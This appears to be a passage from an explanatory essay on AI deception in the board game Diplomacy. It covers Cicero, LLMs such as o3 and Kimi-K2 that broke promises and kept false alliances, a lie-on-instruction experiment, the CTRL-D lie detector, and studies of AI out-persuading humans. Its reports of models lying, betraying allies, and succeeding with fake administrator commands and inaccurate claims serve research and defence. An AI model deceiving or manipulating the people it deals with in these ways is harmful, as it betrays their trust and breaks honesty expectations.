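The best-known claims about lying in these games are about models not included in the promise count. Alex Duffy, the paper's first author, launched the project in June 2025 on the technology newsletter Every. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models and allows each to send up to five messages per negotiation phase. Duffy wrote that o3 schemed and manipulated other models, while Anthropic's Claude often chose peace over victory. He also quoted an unprompted threat from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1: "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight."

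Other accounts from the project make stronger claims. The launch statement on Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page claims that Claude Opus 4 "refused to betray anyone—even when losing." A version of Every's newsletter on ElevenReader describes o3 maintaining false alliances for dozens of turns, and says the team ran dozens of games. These are anecdotes from people who watched the games, and neither account includes a count of the promises o3 or Claude made and broke.

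As most models gained supply centers, they rated more of the other players as enemies, but Claude Opus 4 did not, which fits the stories about Claude. The rating measures how a model classifies other players, not whether it keeps its promises to them.

The paper also describes individual betrayals. In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew two armies. Italy complied, but Kimi-K2 invaded it anyway in spring 1908, three movement turns after the ultimatum. In another game, o3 demanded Constantinople from Kimi-K2 in return for a ceasefire, took it, and then moved to capture Ankara as well. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate Kimi-K2's behavior toward weaker and stronger opponents, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often either model betrayed other players.

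### What prompts changed

Prompts strongly affected how aggressively the models played. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly forceful sets of instructions, the last of which told models that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards." Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten instead of three. In Every's August 2025 follow-up, *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, Duffy reported that an aggressive prompt turned GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender."

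None of these results measures whether aggressive prompts led to more broken promises. A model that holds less often might break more promises by attacking neighbors it had agreed to leave alone, but it might also keep more by carrying out joint attacks it had agreed to. Researchers could test this with the project's replay method, which can rerun a single turn up to 120 times for less than $10. They would have to replay the same negotiation with different prompts and count the promises broken under each.

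The team tested an explicit instruction to lie. Turkey, which every other player considered an enemy, had one negotiation phase to improve its relations with them. The researchers told the model playing Turkey to use a particular method, such as reason, a sincere apology or a lie, and tried each one 20 times. Mistral-Small played the other six powers. Lying changed a player's rating of Turkey 11% of the time, more often than reason or appeals to empathy or fairness did. A fake administrator's command, which told the recipient to obey Turkey, worked 31% of the time. The experiment shows how easily Mistral-Small could be misled, but it doesn't measure how often models lie without instructions.

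### Where newer models stand

The figures from *Democratizing Diplomacy* appear to be the latest published rates of promise-breaking by language models in full-press Diplomacy, and all four models date from 2025. Researchers have used the game to study newer models, but for other purposes. For example, *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a variant set in ancient China. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* ranks Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 by performance, not by whether they keep promises.

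More recent evidence on promises comes from simpler games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (April 2026) tested nine frontier models in six one-turn games where each player publicly announced an action and could then privately choose another. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios. Most of the models usually did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise.

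That rate includes departures that helped the other players or everyone, so it is not a measure of selfish lying. The researchers also went through every combination of announcements, including some that a model might never have chosen. And a one-turn game leaves no time for the punishment that kept the Learned Deviator honest.

The scoring also affects how tempting betrayal is. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi and colleagues (2023) argue that standard Diplomacy encourages deception and betrayal because one player's gain is another's loss. In their variant, a player earns points each winter equal to their supply centers minus their units. Someone with six centers and four units earns two points, so players gain by disarming if they can trust their neighbors. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) used this variant to study translation between players. Counting the promises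 the same models break in each version would help show how much of their conduct comes from the scoring.

### Warning the listener

In *Should I Trust You?*, from February 2025, Wongkamjan and colleagues used Cicero's value function to defend against deception by detecting offers that are too good to be true. Their system, CTRL-D, first identifies the moves that the sender of a message proposes for the recipient and the moves that the sender promises to make. It then compares the outcomes if the sender keeps or breaks the promise.

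Call the recipient *i* and the sender *j*. The proposed moves are âᵢ and âⱼ, and the moves each would otherwise play are aᵢ and aⱼ. CTRL-D calculates three quantities:

bait = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ)

switch = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ)

edge = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

The bait is what the recipient would gain by accepting an honest offer. The switch is what they would lose if they accepted and the sender broke the promise. The edge is what the sender would gain from tricking them.

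Suppose Austria asks Italy to move its army from Venice to Tyrolia and promises to stay in Trieste, but could attack Venice instead. With invented values:

| Italy's move | Austria's move | Italy's expected score | Austria's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to Tyrolia | Stays in Trieste | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Stays in Venice | Stays in Trieste | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Goes to Tyrolia | Attacks Venice | 0.09 | 0.20 |
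| Stays in Venice | Attacks Venice | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The offer is attractive (bait of 0.03), dangerous to accept (switch of 0.09) and profitable for Austria to break (edge of 0.06). An honest Austria could make the same offer, so these numbers measure temptation rather than intent. CTRL-D therefore combines them with the message's wording in a classifier trained on messages that human players had marked as true or false.

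The researchers tested the system on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, from the twelve human games described earlier. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the system flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| CTRL-D with proposals corrected by hand | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly whether a message is deceptive | 9.5% | 55.1% |
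| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing promises with Cicero's predicted orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| An earlier text-based classifier | 26.3% | 17.1% |

CTRL-D caught 19 of the 80 lies with one false alarm. Because it flagged only 20 messages, its true precision could plausibly be from about 76% to 99%. Random flagging would have had a precision of 8%. The false alarm was a German promise not to interfere with a Russian move, which Germany kept even though it could have gained by breaking it. Llama, a small model from Meta, caught more lies when asked directly, but it flagged almost half of all messages.

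The researchers wanted to warn players about any offer that might be deceptive, so they aimed for high recall, but CTRL-D missed three quarters of the lies. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 were in messages that contained no proposed moves to evaluate. CTRL-D would have had nothing to calculate for Cicero's excuse about a girlfriend, and little for a false expression of friendship.

The researchers also ran CTRL-D on Meta's data, which includes messages from people and Cicero. It flagged 1.4% of the messages it examined. Human reviewers compared the promises in the flagged messages with the final orders and judged 72.7% of those messages deceptive. By that standard, a sincere promise that the sender later broke would count as deception. The data had no labels for lies, so the researchers could not measure how many CTRL-D missed. They have not yet tested whether its warnings help people during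 a game.

The table below compares Cicero with these agents. The rates in the last column cannot be used to rank the agents by honesty, because they have different denominators and come from games against different opponents.

| Agent and date of results | Language | Trained for Diplomacy | Honesty control | Observed deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, 2022 | None | Yes | None | No promises to break; sometimes turned on allies |
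| Kramár and colleagues' baseline negotiators, 2022 | Formal contracts | Yes | Always keep contracts | None, by design |
| Conditional Deviator, 2022 | Formal contracts | Yes | None | Broke contracts for slight gains; won two to three times as often as baseline negotiators |
| Learned Deviator, 2022 | Formal contracts | Yes | None of its own; other agents punished it | Broke 0.2% to 0.3% of contracts |
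| Cicero, 2022 and 2024 | English | Yes | Messages tied to its current plan, with filters | Individual falsehoods and broken promises; under 1% of messages flagged as broken commitments in 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3, Mistral-Small and Kimi-K2, 2025 | English | No | None in the game software | Broke 35% to 51% of promises on average, including failures to act |
| o3 and Claude Opus 4, 2025 | English | No | None in the game software | Anecdotes of betrayal by o3 and of loyalty by Claude; no count of broken promises |

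## What Cicero shows about narrowness, capability and agency

Cicero can only play Diplomacy, while the chatbots that broke promises in *Democratizing Diplomacy* can discuss almost anything. The range of things a system can do (its generality) is therefore a poor guide to whether it will keep its promises. Generality is also separate from how well the system does those things (capability) and whether it chooses its actions to reach a goal (agency), and Cicero ranks very differently on each of the three.

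### Three separate scales

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy (how far a system acts without outside direction), efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings, combined with how much those surroundings matter to people), goal complexity, and generality. The paper rates several systems, including ChatGPT-3.5 and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. It does not rate Cicero, but its definitions suggest the scores in the last column.

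| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Cicero (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Efficacy | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Goal complexity | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Generality | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Cicero's efficacy is the hardest to rate. AlphaGo gets a 1 because it can change nothing except a Go board. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2 because its answers can influence what people think and decide, even though it can't act on the world directly. Cicero's orders affected only a simulated map, but its messages influenced other players' decisions, which supports a 2. Those players acted only within the game, so a 1 would also be defensible.

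Cicero's generality is easier to rate. It handled both language and strategy, but its skills were useful only in Diplomacy, and perhaps only on the standard map. The scientist and author Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis discussed this three days after Meta's announcement, in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished. They expected human players to cope with a map of Europe in 1400, or with forces that could travel by air, but their best guess was that Cicero would need retraining almost from scratch.

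None of the four dimensions measures how well a system performs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a scale for that by Morris and colleagues (2024). On this scale, an "expert" system matches the 90th percentile of skilled adults and a "virtuoso" matches the 99th. AlphaGo counts as a virtuoso at its one task. Cicero had a higher average score than 42 of the 45 people who played more than one league game. That would make it roughly an expert, if league players count as skilled adults, though the margins of error are wide. Its talk alone would rank lower, since its attempts to persuade people in the 2024 games succeeded about half as often as human attempts.

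Cicero was also an agent, in the sense that it predicted its opponents' moves and chose its own moves based on how much they were expected to contribute to a goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't require an agent to have humanlike mental states. Their example is a robot that finds its way around a room without humanlike beliefs about the room.

But Cicero's agency had limits. Its developers fixed its goal, a share of the final score, and it could not adopt another. Its inputs covered only the current game, so it could not retaliate for an earlier one or build up trust to exploit in the next. It also looked further ahead when choosing moves than when writing messages, which it judged only by their effect on the current turn.

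### Why a narrow system can still manipulate

Cicero's narrowness suggests a quick way to dismiss the whole dispute:

1. Cicero can operate in only one domain.
2. A system that can operate in only one domain is a mere tool, which does not choose what it does for the effect on people.
3. Something that does not choose what it does for the effect on people cannot manipulate them.
4. Therefore, Cicero cannot manipulate people.

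The first premise is true, and the third is plausible on any definition of manipulation that requires intent. Cicero contradicts the second. Although it played only Diplomacy, its value-based filter discarded messages based on how the recipient would probably respond, and it chose proposals by how much it would gain if the recipient accepted.

The argument seems convincing only if "tool" changes its meaning partway through. If a tool is a system that pursues a goal other people gave it, then Cicero is a tool, but the third premise becomes the claim that nothing with an assigned goal can manipulate. That claim is false, because a salesperson on commission pursues a goal someone else set and can manipulate customers.

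Even if one rejects the argument, whether Cicero manipulated anyone still depends on how one defines manipulation and on what players agreed to when they joined the game.

### What narrowness did limit

Cicero could only submit legal orders and write messages to the six other players. It could not spend money, open an account or contact someone after the game. Brown and colleagues also blocked messages that contained web addresses, email addresses or common names. The connection to webDiplomacy removed personal information from players' messages before Cicero received them.

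The stakes were also low. An opponent who believed a false promise could lose supply centers, and perhaps a game lasting up to two hours. Cicero talked to at most six people at a time and to 82 in the whole league.

Not all of these limits came from narrowness. The rules of Diplomacy set the number of opponents per game, but Meta decided how many games Cicero would enter. People could also play for money, which would raise the stakes without making Cicero any more general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly argue that the efficacy of the same underlying model can vary hugely depending on its tools and surroundings. A safety assessment based only on Cicero's narrowness would miss such changes.

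Talking to people also has some effects outside the game. Brown and colleagues noticed that Cicero overused "he," "him" and "his." Of the common pronouns in its training messages, 75% were masculine and 1% feminine. They warned that Cicero might misgender other players or reinforce stereotypes about who plays board games. Confining Cicero to Diplomacy did not prevent this problem, which has nothing to do with winning.

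### The ingredients of manipulation risk

If narrowness is a poor guide to the risk of manipulation, other factors must explain that risk. Cicero's case suggests five: payoffs that conflict with the listener's, a model of how the listener will respond, a way to communicate with people, selection of messages by their effect, and tactics copied from humans. Cicero had all five, so its record can't show which mattered most, but other evidence partly separates them.

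| Ingredient | Form it took in Cicero | Closest evidence on it alone | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting payoffs | Seven players divided a fixed total score | Kramár and colleagues' agents broke contracts when it paid, and kept over 99% when others punished them | Cicero playing under a scoring rule that rewards cooperation |
| Model of the listener | A forecast of each opponent's orders | Agents without planning scored much lower, but they also lacked the rest of the planner | Cicero with forecasts that ignore its own messages |
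| Channel to people | Private text messages | Silencing Cicero cut its score against imitation agents by more than half | A silent Cicero playing against people |
| Selection by effect | The value-based filter and the choice of proposals | Experts preferred the messages the filter kept, but nobody measured their influence | Cicero with only this filter switched off |
| Copied human tactics | A language model trained on millions of human messages | The excuse about a girlfriend, which no known step selected for its effect | A language model trained without the human lies |

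The evidence on payoffs is the strongest, because the agents' behavior changed when Kramár and colleagues changed the consequences of breaking a contract. Their agents had no language, so conflicting payoffs are enough to produce broken agreements but can't by themselves explain misleading sentences. The girlfriend excuse suggests that a system can produce a false statement by imitation, without selecting it for any advantage, though it is a single anecdote.

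Cicero's model of its listeners was also fairly simple. Marcus and Davis point out that Cicero succeeded without directly representing thoughts such as "France thinks that Belgium is moving to Holland." It predicted players' orders, and a message was useful if it changed those predictions. A system therefore doesn't need a detailed picture of someone's mind to choose messages for their effect on that person.

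Selection by effect is harmful mainly in combination with conflicting payoffs. Between allies with a shared interest, Cicero's filter usually favored clear, truthful messages.

### Did reinforcement learning teach Cicero to lie?

Park and colleagues discuss Cicero among special-use systems that developers trained with reinforcement learning. They write that many such systems have "learned how to deceive as a means to accomplish their corresponding tasks." Cicero's self-play games contained no messages, so it could not have learned to lie by trying out lies during training and winning more games with them, though a reader of that passage could easily conclude that it did.

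Meta's team trained the language model separately, by adjusting it to minimize this quantity for each human message:

L = −Σₖ log p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, z)

Here yₖ is the *k*-th word or part of a word in the message, x is the situation, and z is the set of orders the team had labeled the message with. L falls when the model gives a higher probability to what the person wrote. The formula has no term that rewards winning the game or convincing the recipient.

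Winning indirectly influenced what Cicero wrote, because the team had it imitate the most highly rated players, roughly the top 20%. If those players used certain deceptive tactics more often than others did, Cicero could have picked up those tactics along with their style. But it would have learned them from people, not from its own trial and error.

Bakhtin and colleagues give another reason to keep language out of self-play, citing earlier work in which agents that used language in self-play did well at their task but ended up with language no one could interpret. Meta AI's announcement (2022) may have added to the confusion by describing the technology as "controlling natural language generation via planning and RL" (reinforcement learning). That is accurate in that the planner used a value function from reinforcement learning and then gave the language model the moves to write about,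 but it doesn't mean that the language model itself learned from rewards.

Reinforcement learning contributed to Cicero's broken promises through the value function, but it probably wasn't essential even there. One test version had a value function learned only from human games. Nobody counted how often that version broke promises, but it used the same planning rule, so it too would have broken an agreement whenever it estimated a large enough gain.

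AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, fits the claim better. Park and colleagues report that it learned to send forces to an area as a distraction rather than to attack there. A feint consists of moves, and training can reward moves that win. Cicero's deceptive messages weren't connected to a reward in this way, so we can't learn from Cicero what happens when developers reward a language model directly for the effect of what it writes.

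### Could the methods leave the game?

Diplomacy is an extreme case because, as The Conversation notes, it is a zero-sum game. Most real negotiations offer both sides something to gain, and people who break contracts may be sued or lose customers. Cicero's rate of broken promises, even if measured accurately, would therefore poorly predict the rate for a system that schedules meetings or buys supplies.

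However, conflicts of interest also occur outside games. Researchers on cooperation in AI, whom Brown and colleagues quote, wrote that "real-world relationships almost always involve a mixture of common and conflicting interests," and suggested studying such relationships in Diplomacy for this reason. A system that selects messages by their effect could mislead a customer when the seller gains from the customer's mistake. This mechanism could operate in other settings even if deception occurs there at a different rate than in Diplomacy.

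Meta AI wrote that although Cicero could only play Diplomacy, the technology behind it was "relevant to many real world applications." Its examples were an assistant that teaches someone a new skill over a long conversation and video-game characters that respond to a player's motivations. It also called Diplomacy a "safe sandbox" for research on how people and AI interact.

Brown and colleagues gave "defrauding a conversational partner of money" as an example of a possible harmful use. They also acknowledged that making an AI system follow someone's intentions is not always desirable, because the person may intend harm. This concern applies to Cicero's main honesty control, which ties messages to a plan. The control makes a system more honest if it can discuss the plan openly, but helps it commit fraud if a swindler supplies the plan.

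Brown and colleagues mentioned two possible safeguards: methods for telling machine-written text from human text, and rules requiring bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings. Meta's experiment relied on players not knowing about the bot, so it could not test whether disclosure would protect them.

Marcus and Davis were more doubtful that anyone could easily reuse Cicero, whether for good or harmful purposes. They admired it as the deepest integration of language and action in any AI system yet, but stressed how much of it people had built by hand. Experts had designed its separate modules and prepared special training data for many of them. For the nonsense filters alone, annotators labeled 3,267 messages from 21 games. They contrasted this with AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess entirely through self-play and could learn to play on a larger Go board with little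 new human work. They wrote that to adapt Cicero to a new version of Diplomacy, Meta would have to wait until people had played another 125,000 games.

They concluded that the general approach might be useful elsewhere but that little of the specific design might carry over. This weakens any claim that Cicero was close to becoming a general-purpose manipulator. Cicero is also poor evidence that manipulation emerges by itself as AI systems grow, because Meta's engineers deliberately built the step that selected messages by their effect. But the difficulty of reusing Cicero's design is reassuring only if persuasive systems need a design like it.

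### Persuasion without a planner

By 2026, general-purpose models could persuade people very effectively without a planner like Cicero's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The researchers compared each group with a control group that chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

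| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the policies themselves. Their coaching let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost.

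In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The models' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they provided. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held an AI model to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the effect.

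Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were wrong. In this setting, false information could help a persuader without any part of the system choosing it because it was false.

Cicero's gains from writing a lot to imitation agents had a different cause. Those agents responded to the number of messages, not the number of claims in them.

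These results are a serious objection to treating Cicero's planner as the main source of the danger. The models had no value function for the conversation and no filter that compared messages by their predicted effect. But the researchers still chose strategies for their effect. In the policy experiments, they told the models to focus on providing information because earlier studies had found this the most persuasive strategy. In the donation experiment, they chose a strategy that had worked in earlier research on political action. Cicero selected individual messages, whereas here people selected a general approach and the model wrote the messages.

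The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants had volunteered for online studies and typically spent 14 minutes on a policy discussion, which a campaign might find hard to arrange with the general public.

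Persuading someone with facts, even at great length, isn't necessarily manipulation, and these experiments did not test whether a model would keep an agreement. The models argued for an assigned position, and then the conversation ended. They had no later move in which to profit from the other person's trust, whereas Cicero had one every time it submitted its orders.
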